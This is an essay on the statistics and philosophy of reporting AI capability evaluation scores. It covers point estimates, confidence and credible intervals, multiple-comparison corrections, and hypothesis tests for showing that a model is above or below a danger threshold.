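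Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that an improbable guess can be sensible because people weigh the chance of being right against how informative the guess is. In their example, past applicants' choices suggest that a student has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both good guesses, but "Yale or Stanford" is odd because it leaves out Harvard, which is likelier than Stanford. Applied to a rate given in hundredths, the same rule allows the guess "0.30". It also allows a range such as 0.12 to 0.53, which leaves out no rate more probable than one it includes. The choice between them depends on how much a person values informativeness, so the theory permits the exact guess without favouring it.

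Critics doubt that belief is this weak. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre rely partly on linguistic tests, one of which uses the fact that people usually hear "I don't believe it will rain" as "I believe it won't". Clarke's *Strong Belief is Ordinary* points to other everyday expressions for attributing belief that fail these tests. So even if "believe" and "think" have a weak sense, ordinary speakers may also have a stronger notion of belief. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* raises a separate problem about beliefs in conditionals, such as "if it rains, the match will be off".

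This dispute has limited bearing on capability scores, because defenders of weak belief don't think that weakly believing a claim entitles anyone to assert it or use it as a premise. Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, hold that what people think and what they are sure of both affect how they should act, but in quite different ways. A reader can weakly believe 0.30 as a best guess. But an institute that publishes "the success rate is 0.30" makes an assertion, and a developer who compares 0.30 with a capability threshold uses it as a premise, so both need more than weak belief.

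### Using a number as a premise

A person can accept a claim as a premise without believing it. In a 1992 book, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen treated belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of reasoning from it. People can choose what to put into a calculation even though they can't choose what feels true to them.

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe what it says about observable things. By analogy, an analyst who sees 3 successes in 10 runs might accept a model in which every run succeeds with probability 0.30, believing only that it fits that tally. But the analyst could equally accept 0.25 or 0.35, since each makes exactly 3 successes in 10 about 25% likely, against 27% for 0.30. Choosing 0.30 is therefore mostly a matter of convenience.

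Using a single rate is harmless in some calculations but not in others. A security team that expects ten similar intrusion attempts and accepts a rate of 0.30 will plan for three successes. Averaging over all the rates, weighted by the credences of the reader who started with an even spread, gives 3.3, which hardly changes the plan. But if the team wants the chance that all ten attempts fail, a rate of 0.30 gives 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, while the average over all the rates gives 5.5%. Using 0.30 alone nearly halves the answer because it leaves out the lower rates, at which ten failures are much more likely.

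Isaac Levi held that acceptance serves the search for truth and not only practical convenience. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), he treated it as a gamble in which the inquirer risks error to gain information. An inquirer who divides the possible rates into 100 equal ranges and values information as highly as Levi's rule permits will reject every range with a credence below 1/100. After 3 successes in 10 runs, even this inquirer does not accept 0.30 alone, because rates from about 0.12 to 0.53 remain, much the same as Evans's plausible region.

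A reader can thus accept a published score, without believing it to be exact, for a calculation in which the likely error makes no difference. Its publishers can't check this for every reader, since they don't know what each will calculate.

### Aiming close to the truth

Karl Popper thought science could progress by replacing false theories with other false theories that are closer to the truth. In 1963 he proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. If the true success rate is 0.31, "exactly 0.30" therefore counts as no closer to the truth than "exactly 0.90".

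Ilkka Niiniluoto, among others, started instead from a measure of distance between possible answers. For a success rate, the distance can be the gap between the stated rate and the true one. An inquirer who doesn't know the true rate can average the distance over their credences and look for the answer with the smallest expected distance. For the reader who began with an even spread, 0.30 has an expected distance of about 11 percentage points after 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 1 point after 300 in 1,000.

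After ten runs, this reader's expected gap is smallest at 0.32 and the expected squared gap is smallest at 0.33, so either number is a slightly better answer than 0.30. Someone who wants to be close to the true value can sincerely offer either one while being sure that it isn't exactly right. Wanting to be close is therefore a good reason to publish a point estimate, but not to believe it.

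## What does an interval entitle a reader to believe?

An evaluator might report with 95% confidence that Mythos Preview's success rate on "The Last Ones" is between 7% and 65%. Strictly, the 95% describes the method that produced the range, though most readers would take it as the probability that the true rate lies in that range. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about what the 95% allows anyone to conclude about the range itself.

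### Coverage belongs to a method

Let p be the true success rate, X the tally of successes, and C a method that turns each possible tally into an interval. The method's coverage at p is

coverage(p) = P_p(C(X) contains p)

where P_p is the probability if the true rate is p. A 95% confidence method is one whose coverage is at least 0.95 at every possible value of p. Martin (2017), in *A mathematical characterization of confidence as valid belief*, defines it this way, by putting a floor under the lowest coverage at any value. Evaluators can therefore rely on the method without knowing the true rate, so long as their other assumptions hold, such as the independence of the runs.

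In the formula, the tally varies while the rate stays fixed. Ten runs have eleven possible tallies, so a method for ten runs is a list of eleven intervals, which anyone could write down before the test begins. In the Clopper-Pearson method (described below), the intervals for tallies of 0 to 6 contain 0.30, and those for 7 to 10 do not. If the true rate is 0.30, 99% of batches produce tallies of 0 to 6, so the method's coverage at 0.30 is 99%. Once the testers have counted 3 successes, the tally is fixed too, and the interval from 7% to 65% either contains the true rate or doesn't.

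### Four intervals for 3 successes in 10 runs

The most common method, the normal approximation, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If s is the score and n the number of runs, the interval is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

For 3 of 10 this gives 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.145, or 2% to 58%.

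This method is weak because it calculates the standard deviation from the score. If all ten runs fail, s is 0, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. An evaluator who trusted it would conclude that the rate is exactly zero, which ten failures alone cannot establish. Scores of 1 or 2 out of 10 produce lower limits below zero.

Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, works out the standard deviation from each candidate rate instead. It keeps every rate p that satisfies

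|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, that is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or 11% to 60%.

The Clopper-Pearson method, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each possible number of successes instead of a bell curve. For 3 successes in ten runs, it gives an interval of 6.7% to 65.2%. If the true success rate were at the lower limit, ten runs would produce 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, they would produce 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

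The fourth interval is a Bayesian credible interval, a range that holds 95% of a reader's credence. If a reader starts with equal credence in every success rate p and then sees 3 successes and 7 failures, their credence becomes proportional to p³(1 − p)⁷, which is a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 8. Cutting 2.5% of the credence from each end leaves an interval from 11% to 61%.

| Method | Interval for 3 of 10 | Interval for 0 of 10 | Coverage if the true rate is 0.30 | Coverage if the true rate is 0.05 |
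|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2% to 58% | 0% to 0% | 84% | 40% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 0% to 28% | 92% | 91% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7% to 65% | 0% to 31% | 99% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 0.2% to 28% | 92% | 91% |

Each coverage figure is the sum of the probabilities of the tallies whose intervals contain the true rate. The normal approximation does worst when successes are rare. At a true rate of 0.05, a batch of ten runs contains no successes 60% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true rate.

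Only Clopper-Pearson meets the strict definition of a 95% method, which requires at least 95% coverage at every true rate. Wilson's coverage is above 95% at some rates and below it at others, and averages about 95% over all rates. The Bayesian interval's coverage averages exactly 95% if every rate is equally likely. Clopper-Pearson's coverage exceeds 95% because ten runs have so few possible counts, and this makes its intervals wider.

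### Tests on simulated benchmarks

Many evaluators of language models compute intervals with the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In the position paper *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how badly this approximation does on small benchmarks. To know the true success rates, they simulated the data, drawing 100 rates at random from between 0 and 1 and generating 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then computed intervals by several methods, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

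On the small datasets, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate much less often than their stated level. An exact calculation for ten questions, with every true rate equally likely, shows that the "95%" interval contains the true rate about 77% of the time on average. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the score varies, also fell short. Its interval too has zero width after ten failures, because resampling failures produces only failures. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated levels at every dataset size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. With 100 questions, the differences between methods were much smaller.

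Bowyer and colleagues also computed intervals for real results on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. For some of the six models, the normal approximation gave limits outside the range from 0 to 1 or an interval of zero width. Their warning applies to some large benchmarks too, because evaluators often split these into small sub-tasks. FrontierMath, for example, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three problems.

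For a single score, they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They prefer Bayesian intervals for comparing two models on a small benchmark, where the normal approximation's coverage was again far below its stated level. They accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands of questions, but point out that the alternatives are as easy to compute and perform no worse at that size.

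The simulation favored the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees that its coverage averages 95%. When the researchers drew the rates from other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal approximation and was often better. This result is weaker, but it is enough to support the case against the normal approximation.

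Wilson intervals are less clearly preferable to Clopper-Pearson intervals when the capability is dangerous. Average coverage matters to someone who tests many models with widely spread success rates. A regulator may care about one small range of rates, perhaps those near zero or near a capability threshold, and coverage there can be poor even when the average is good. It may be reasonable to accept the wider Clopper-Pearson intervals to get at least 95% coverage at every rate.

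### Three fallacies

Even if the evaluator's method has good coverage, the reader has only one interval. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) argue in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* that researchers commonly draw three conclusions from an interval that coverage doesn't support. The most basic, which they call the fundamental confidence fallacy, is that this interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value because 95% of the method's intervals contain it. Many trained people reason this way. In a survey of Dutch students and researchers described by Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, only about 2% rejected all six mistaken statements about an interval.

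An extreme case shows that coverage alone means little. Suppose an institute rolls a twenty-sided die instead of testing the model. It publishes an empty interval on a 20 and "0% to 100%" on any other roll. This method has exactly 95% coverage, whatever the true rate is. But a reader who sees the published interval shouldn't be 95% confident that it contains the true rate, because "0% to 100%" certainly does and the empty interval certainly doesn't.

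Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a more realistic example. A ten-metre submersible has lost contact with its support ship, and its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the stretch between them contains the hatch half the time and is a 50% confidence interval for its position. If the bubbles surface nine metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, and the hatch is certainly between them. If they surface half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere along a stretch of nine and a half metres, and the interval contains it only about 5% of the time. The rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are, so they should not stay 50% confident that the hatch is between them.

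The bubbles also illustrate the precision fallacy, which is to read a narrow interval as a sign of precise knowledge. Here the narrowest intervals come from the least informative bubbles. The same can happen with capability scores. If a model succeeds in five of ten runs, the normal approximation gives a margin of 31 percentage points either side of 50%. If it fails all ten, the margin is zero, even though ten failures don't establish the success rate exactly.

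The likelihood fallacy is to assume that values inside an interval are more credible than values outside it, but an interval can exclude credible values. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval excludes almost every place where the hatch could be. When all ten attempts fail, the normal approximation gives an interval that excludes every rate above zero.

A better method avoids these last two absurdities but not the fundamental fallacy. Suppose an institute tests 1,000 models, of which 990 have a true success rate of 5% and 10 have a rate of 30%. It gives each model ten runs and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval. About 99% of the intervals contain the true rate. But about ten of the models with a 5% rate and about three of those with a 30% rate will succeed in exactly three runs. All of these models get the interval from 7% to 65%, which excludes 5%, so it contains the true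 rate for only about one in five of them.

### Acting without believing

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, did not think they justified belief. In his account, a researcher collects data, computes two limits and states that the true value lies between them. A researcher who follows this routine makes false statements at most 5% of the time. Morey and colleagues quote his view that when we use an interval, we "decide to behave as if we actually knew" that it contains the true value. He called this step inductive behaviour and denied that it involved any reasoning or belief.

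Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, uses Richard Royall's distinction between what to believe, what to do and what the data are evidence for. Neyman answered the question of what to do, and his "behave as if" is close to acceptance. An institute that publishes hundreds of intervals a year could adopt his routine as a policy. Because the coverage holds at every true rate, the long-run share of its intervals that miss the true rate should stay at or below 5%, whatever mix of models it tests.

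Neyman's policy is less useful to someone deciding whether to release one model, because a low error rate across other people's decisions does not tell them how likely this one is to go wrong. The policy also allows one error in twenty without distinguishing between an interval that misses a dangerous model's true rate and one that misses a harmless model's.

Some dispute the claim that coverage tells a reader nothing about the interval in hand. Neyman famously said that one cannot give the true value a 95% probability of lying in a particular computed interval. Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018), a blog post replying to Morey and colleagues, argues that this remark doesn't establish the claim. In Neyman's framework, an unknown constant either lies between two numbers or doesn't, so the only available probabilities are 1 and 0. According to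 the post, this is a trivial fact about how he used the word "probability", and it doesn't rule out drawing conclusions from the data. The post is fair about that remark, but Neyman explicitly rejected belief elsewhere, so a defender of belief needs an argument that he did not supply.

### Belief from a reliable method

Reliabilism offers such an argument, because it evaluates a belief by how often the method that produced it yields true beliefs. Believing the exact point estimate is unreliable by this standard, but computing a 95% interval and believing that the true rate lies in it yields a true belief at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate is. Martin, citing Goldman, appeals to the same idea when he says that belief in a confidence interval is justified because the method behind it is reliable.

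This also meets Lin's stricter demand that the method be reliable in every world that fits the evaluator's assumptions, since coverage is at least 95% in each. The reader does not need a prior. They only have to believe that the true rate is between 7% and 65%, without attaching a probability to that claim.

An interval belongs to many groups, and the share of intervals that are right can differ between them. The submarine's interval belongs to the group of all intervals the method produces, half of which are right, and to the group from bubbles half a metre apart, 5% of which are right. Ronald Fisher called such groups relevant subsets. A rescuer who knows the distance between the bubbles has no good reason to judge the interval by the wider group. Likewise, someone who knows that 99% of models have a success rate of 5% knows that most intervals from 7% to 65% are wrong, however often the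 method is right overall.

So the reliabilist is best understood as allowing a reader to believe that the rate lies in the interval unless they know something that marks this case as one where the method does worse. With a single model on a new test, the reader may know nothing of that kind. But evaluators often know something relevant, such as how earlier models scored or whether testers saw signs of cheating, and then coverage alone isn't enough to justify the belief.

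### Credence requires a prior

Bayesians put background knowledge into the prior. In the example of 1,000 models, the known mix of rates serves as the prior, and Bayes's rule gives the correct answer of about one in five. Given the prior and the data, the reader's credence that the true value lies in a 95% credible interval is 0.95, which is what most people think a 95% confidence interval means.

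Readers with different priors get different credible intervals from the same data. Thornton and Xie (2023), in *An Exploration of Parameter Duality in Statistical Inference*, illustrate this with a version of Thomas Bayes's thought experiment. One player rolls a ball along a table of length 1 and secretly marks where it stops. Another ball then rolls 14 times and stops to the left of the mark 3 times. Someone estimating the mark's position with a prior that favours positions near the left edge gets a 95% credible interval from 0.058 to 0.432. Someone whose prior favours positions past the middle gets 0.133 to 0.535. If these were success rates and the capability threshold were 0.50, only the second interval would include the threshold.

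Unlike a prior based on real information, a uniform prior chosen for lack of information can't settle such a disagreement. Thornton and Xie therefore want to judge Bayesian intervals partly by their coverage, the frequentist standard.

Perezgonzalez (2017), commenting on Morey and colleagues, suggests that confidence and credible intervals may differ little in practice when the priors are uninformative. The intervals for 3 of 10 are consistent with this, since Wilson's runs from 11% to 60% and the Bayesian one from 11% to 61%. A reader who started out considering every rate equally likely could misread Wilson's interval as a credible one and be wrong by only a percentage point, but a reader who knew that high rates are rare could be badly wrong.

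### Degrees of belief that need not sum to one

Ryan Martin, a statistician, thinks that readers without a real prior can have a degree of belief in an interval, but that it should not be a probability. The probabilities a person gives to a claim and its negation must sum to 1, so someone who gives a low probability to "the rate is above 0.50" must give a high one to "the rate is 0.50 or below", even if they have little evidence either way. Martin instead uses belief functions, which let a person withhold belief from both.

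The construction starts from the intervals. As the confidence level falls, the interval shrinks. The plausibility of a particular rate is 1 minus the level at which that rate drops out, so a rate on the edge of the 95% interval has a plausibility of 0.05. The plausibility of a broader claim is that of its most plausible member, and belief in the claim is whatever the plausibility of its negation leaves:

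belief(A) = 1 − plausibility(not A)

With the Clopper-Pearson method and 3 successes in 10 runs, every rate outside the interval from 7% to 65% has a plausibility below 0.05. Belief that the rate lies in that interval is therefore 0.95. Here is how other claims fare:

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is between 7% and 65% | 0.95 | 1 |
| The rate is 0.50 or below | 0.66 | 1 |
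| The rate is above 0.50 | 0 | 0.34 |
| The rate is exactly 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

Beliefs in the two claims about 0.50 sum to 0.66, leaving 0.34 uncommitted. A reader with a uniform prior would have credences of 0.89 and 0.11 in them. In the last row, the point estimate of 0.30 gets no belief because the data don't favour it over nearby values, though they don't count against it.

Martin's case against probabilities rests on the false confidence theorem, which he and colleagues proved. He explains it with a satellite example in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2019). Analysts estimate the distance between two satellites from noisy measurements and calculate the probability that they will collide. Noisier data spreads the probability over more possible positions, so less of it falls in the small region where the satellites would hit each other. With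 enough noise, the calculated probability of a collision is very low even when the measurements point towards one.

The theorem generalises this to any method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Whatever the true value is, there is some false claim about it to which the method will nearly always give a high probability. A trivial example is the claim that the success rate is not exactly 0.30. Every smooth distribution gives this claim a probability of 1, even when the rate is 0.30.

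Critics say the problem affects only trivial claims like this one. Martin (2025) replies in *Possibilistic inferential models* with a simulation in which a standard Bayesian analysis often gave high probability to a false claim about where a sloping line crosses zero. He conjectures that the problem tends to arise with claims about non-linear combinations of several unknowns, such as ratios. Evaluators should therefore be more careful with a claim that a new model is three times as likely to succeed as an old one than with an ordinary claim about one success rate, such as that it is below 0.50, which involves no such combination.

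Martin's belief functions avoid false confidence by assigning a false claim a belief above 0.95 in at most 5% of repetitions. But they can give a decision-maker little guidance. For example, a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.34 do not determine the odds at which to bet that a model is over the threshold. His account is an alternative only to made-up priors, since he says that anyone with genuine prior information should use it and that false confidence is then no concern.

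Neyman's refusal to speak of belief looks too strict when a reader with little background knowledge sees 3 successes in 10 runs. On the reliabilist argument, the reader may believe that the success rate is between 7% and 65%. Martin's functions give that claim a belief of 0.95, and a reader with a uniform prior gives it a credence of 0.98. A reader whose background knowledge makes such rates improbable loses this support and needs a prior that includes that knowledge.

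### Twenty intervals at once

Evaluators rarely publish only one score. Suppose a report gives 95% intervals for twenty tasks, and a reader is entitled to believe each one. It is tempting to conclude that all twenty contain the true rates. If the errors are independent and each interval has exactly 95% coverage, the chance of this is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the combined belief is more likely false than true. On average one of the twenty intervals will be wrong. The method "believe all twenty" therefore fails the reliabilist's test, and the combined claim fails the Lockean one. Philosophers know this as the preface paradox, after an author who believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes.

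The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error equally among the intervals. To keep the chance of any error across twenty intervals to at most 5%, the evaluator allows each an error rate of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, and so computes 99.75% intervals. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%. This holds even if the errors are not independent, as when one faulty testing tool affects every task.

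In large samples, the correction raises the multiplier of the standard deviation from 1.96 to about 3.02, which makes each interval 54% wider. Restoring the original width would take about 2.4 times as many runs on every task. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval grows from 7%–65% to 2%–79%. With a hundred tasks instead of twenty, the large-sample intervals would be 78% wider than the uncorrected ones.

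Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on what the reader wants to conclude. A developer who claims that a model is below the threshold on all twenty tasks needs all twenty intervals to be right at once. So does a journalist who reports only the most alarming result, because the highest of twenty scores tends to be high partly by chance. A reader who cared about one particular task before seeing any results can use its ordinary 95% interval. Someone who wants only a general picture can keep all twenty ordinary intervals and draw a weaker conclusion. If the errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least 17 of the intervals are right, though the report doesn't show which ones.

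## What can a hypothesis test say about a danger threshold?

A developer who must add safeguards above some capability threshold needs to know which side of the threshold a model is on, not its exact success rate. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 50% would sometimes get that result too. A hypothesis test checks whether 3 out of 10 would be surprising enough from such a model to rule out a true rate of 50%.

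### Who has to prove what

Every test starts with a null hypothesis, a claim the evaluator rejects only if the data count strongly against it. The evaluator chooses a significance level, usually 5%, which caps the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis if it is true. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no higher than the significance level. A test against a threshold is one-sided, because only results in one direction count against the null hypothesis.

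Take "the rate is 50% or more" as the null hypothesis. The evaluator does the calculation at exactly 50%, the rate in that range at which a low score is least surprising. Ten runs then produce 3 or fewer successes with probability

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1024 ≈ 0.17

where the four numbers count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes. Something that happens 17% of the time is not surprising enough, so 3 of 10 does not rule out a true rate of 50%.

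The result also doesn't establish a rate above 10%. The null hypothesis here is that the rate is 10% or less, and a model with a rate of exactly 10% would get 3 or more successes in 7% of batches, which is again too often to reject that hypothesis.

A null hypothesis stands whenever the data are weak, so the evaluator's choice of null hypothesis decides who bears the burden of proof. With a threshold of 50% and ten runs, a model presumed safe until shown dangerous is classed as dangerous only if it succeeds in 9 or 10 runs. A model presumed dangerous until shown safe is cleared only if it succeeds in 0 or 1. Any result from 2 to 8 leaves the starting presumption in place, so a model that succeeds in 3 runs is classed as safe under the first rule and dangerous under the second.

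The two rules also reward different behaviour. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, and power grows with the number of runs:

| Runs | Tallies that show a rate above 50% | Tallies that show a rate below 50% | Chance of showing that a model at 70% is above 50%, or that one at 30% is below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | none | 0% |
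| 10 | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 15% |
| 20 | 15 or more | 5 or fewer | 42% |
| 50 | 32 or more | 18 or fewer | 86% |

Under the presumption of safety, a developer whose model succeeds 70% of the time has an 85% chance of passing a ten-run evaluation but only a 14% chance of passing one with fifty runs. With four runs, the model is certain to pass even if it succeeds every time, because a model with a 50% success rate would succeed on all four runs 6% of the time, which is above the test's 5% cutoff. Under the presumption of danger, four runs can never clear a model, and a developer whose model succeeds only 30% of the time has good reason to run fifty.

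The presumption of danger has a drawback too, because it makes models slightly below the threshold hard to clear. An evaluator would need about 600 runs to have an 80% chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 45%. Most developers would not pay for that many, so their model would stay restricted even though it is below the threshold.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains by using a model. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so studies should be planned to have at least 95% power, at a 5% significance level, to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. By that standard, it takes about 65 runs to test whether a model exceeds a 50% threshold if its true success rate is 70%.

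### Tests and intervals give the same information

A test at the 5% level rejects a value exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes it. As Cousins (2018) explains in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, the interval contains all the values under which the observed data would not be among the most extreme results, and the test checks whether one particular value is in the interval. Statisticians therefore build many intervals by "inverting" a test, which means running it on every possible value and keeping those it does not reject.

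For a score of 3 out of 10, one-sided tests at the 5% level reject every rate below 8.7% and every rate above 60.7%, and these limits form a 90% interval. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, from 7% to 65%, is wider because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A regulator can use either interval to find the test result for any threshold, whereas a report that a model "did not exceed the threshold" is useless to a regulator with a different threshold.

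The match holds only if the test and the interval use the same method. Wilson's 95% interval for 3 of 10 starts at 11%, so a reader using it would conclude that the rate is above 10%, contrary to the exact test. The exact test is more trustworthy here because Wilson's method relies on a bell curve, which fits poorly with ten runs and a rate near 10%. If the true rate is 10%, a reader using Wilson's interval has a 7% chance of wrongly concluding that it is higher, rather than the nominal 2.5%.

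Comparing two models requires a different test. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, and the April checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 9 successes in 20 runs as fixed. If the checkpoints have equal success rates, every set of 9 runs is equally likely to be the successful ones. Of the 167,960 possible sets, 62,120 split the successes between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The p-value is therefore about 0.37, so we can't conclude from these tallies alone that the model improved.

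But the results don't show that the rate stayed the same. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each checkpoint would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 50 runs of each.

### Showing that a capability is absent

If a model never succeeds, the calculation is short. With independent runs and a true rate of p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out the rate p at the 95% level, the evaluator needs enough runs to bring this probability down to 0.05:

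(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed without a success | Tokens at 100 million per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 billion |
| 5% | 59 | 5.9 billion |
| 1% | 299 | 29.9 billion |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 300 billion |

When p is small, it takes about 3/p consecutive failures to rule out a success rate of p or higher at the 5% level, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Ten failures in a row rule out only rates above 26%.

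Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026) that evaluators often produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't. They treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test in which the evaluator has to demonstrate safety. Given k successes in n independent trials, the evaluator may conclude that the true rate is below a safety threshold p₀ only if k or fewer successes would be unlikely at a true rate of p₀. When they applied this test to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the policy claims that relied on them.

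A sequential test can also save runs. After each run, the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a safe success rate explains the results so far than a dangerous one, and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, this controls errors just as well as a fixed number of runs and cuts the average number of trials by as much as 40% for a model that lacks the capability. That saving must be relative to fixed plans that are larger than those in the table above and tolerate a few successes. A model with a 10% success rate has a 5.2% chance of failing 28 times in a row, so no test at the 5% level can clear it in fewer than 29 runs, even if every run fails.

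An evaluator who extends a test after seeing the results can lose its 5% limit on wrongly clearing a model. Suppose an evaluator plans 29 runs, enough to rule out a 10% success rate if there are no successes, but sees one. The evaluator then extends the test to 46 runs, the number needed if the plan had allowed one success from the start, and clears the model because no more follow. An evaluator who follows this procedure will clear a model with a true success rate of 10% about 7% of the time, not 5%.

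Testing many capabilities also requires more trials. With the Bonferroni correction, an evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of twenty capabilities needs 57 straight failures on each one, instead of 29. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks. Both positions make sense, because a correction makes the null hypothesis harder to reject, whatever that hypothesis is. This reduces false reassurance if a model is presumed dangerous until shown safe, but makes danger harder to detect if the model is presumed safe.

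The required number of runs becomes impractical when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two rates of harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14. The odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate fall by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size can therefore be good evidence against common failures but very little evidence against rare ones.

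All these calculations assume independent runs that give the model a fair chance. If 29 runs share a broken tool, the evaluator has in effect observed one failure. Weak elicitation also affects every run, and it biases the score downward. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success shows conclusively that a model can do at least that much, but not how much more it can do. *Safety Cases* (2024) asks developers who claim that a model is unable to cause harm to demonstrate a large margin of safety, since later tools might make the model more capable.

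Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model another limit on power, which comes from the choice of tests. They place a model's true danger level y and the threshold y* on one scale, and assume that a test can miss a capability the model has but never finds one it lacks. If tests are equally sensitive everywhere, with sensitivity k, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed the threshold is

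1 − exp(−k(y − y*))

This is zero at the moment of crossing and reaches 95% only when k(y − y*) is about 3. Evaluators can shorten the delay by adding tests just above the threshold, but not by repeating a test the model has already passed.

### "Cannot rule out"

In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its safety framework. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. In hypothesis-testing terms, OpenAI did not reject the null hypothesis that Astra would reach "Critical".

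The phrase "can't rule out" alone gives little information about how dangerous a model is. After ten failures in ten runs, an evaluator can't rule out a success rate of 25%, and after no runs at all, the evaluator can't rule out any rate. The phrase matters mainly because of the burden of proof it implies. OpenAI restricted the work without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the level.

It is unclear whether a statistical test lay behind the statement. A test needs a measurable rate and a number to compare it with, and capability thresholds often include neither. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that thresholds can be fairly abstract, so evaluators measure performance on substitute tasks. For example, they can't check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they may instead check whether the model helps people with a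 multiple-choice exam on the subject. A developer may be unable to rule out a level because the substitute tasks are a poor guide, which more runs would not fix. On 1 September OpenAI went further than "cannot rule out" and made a positive finding when it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### A trial that found no significant difference

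Medical-style trials usually put the burden of proof the other way, with "no effect" as the null hypothesis. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants attempted five tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

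The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing three core tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The one-sided p-value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

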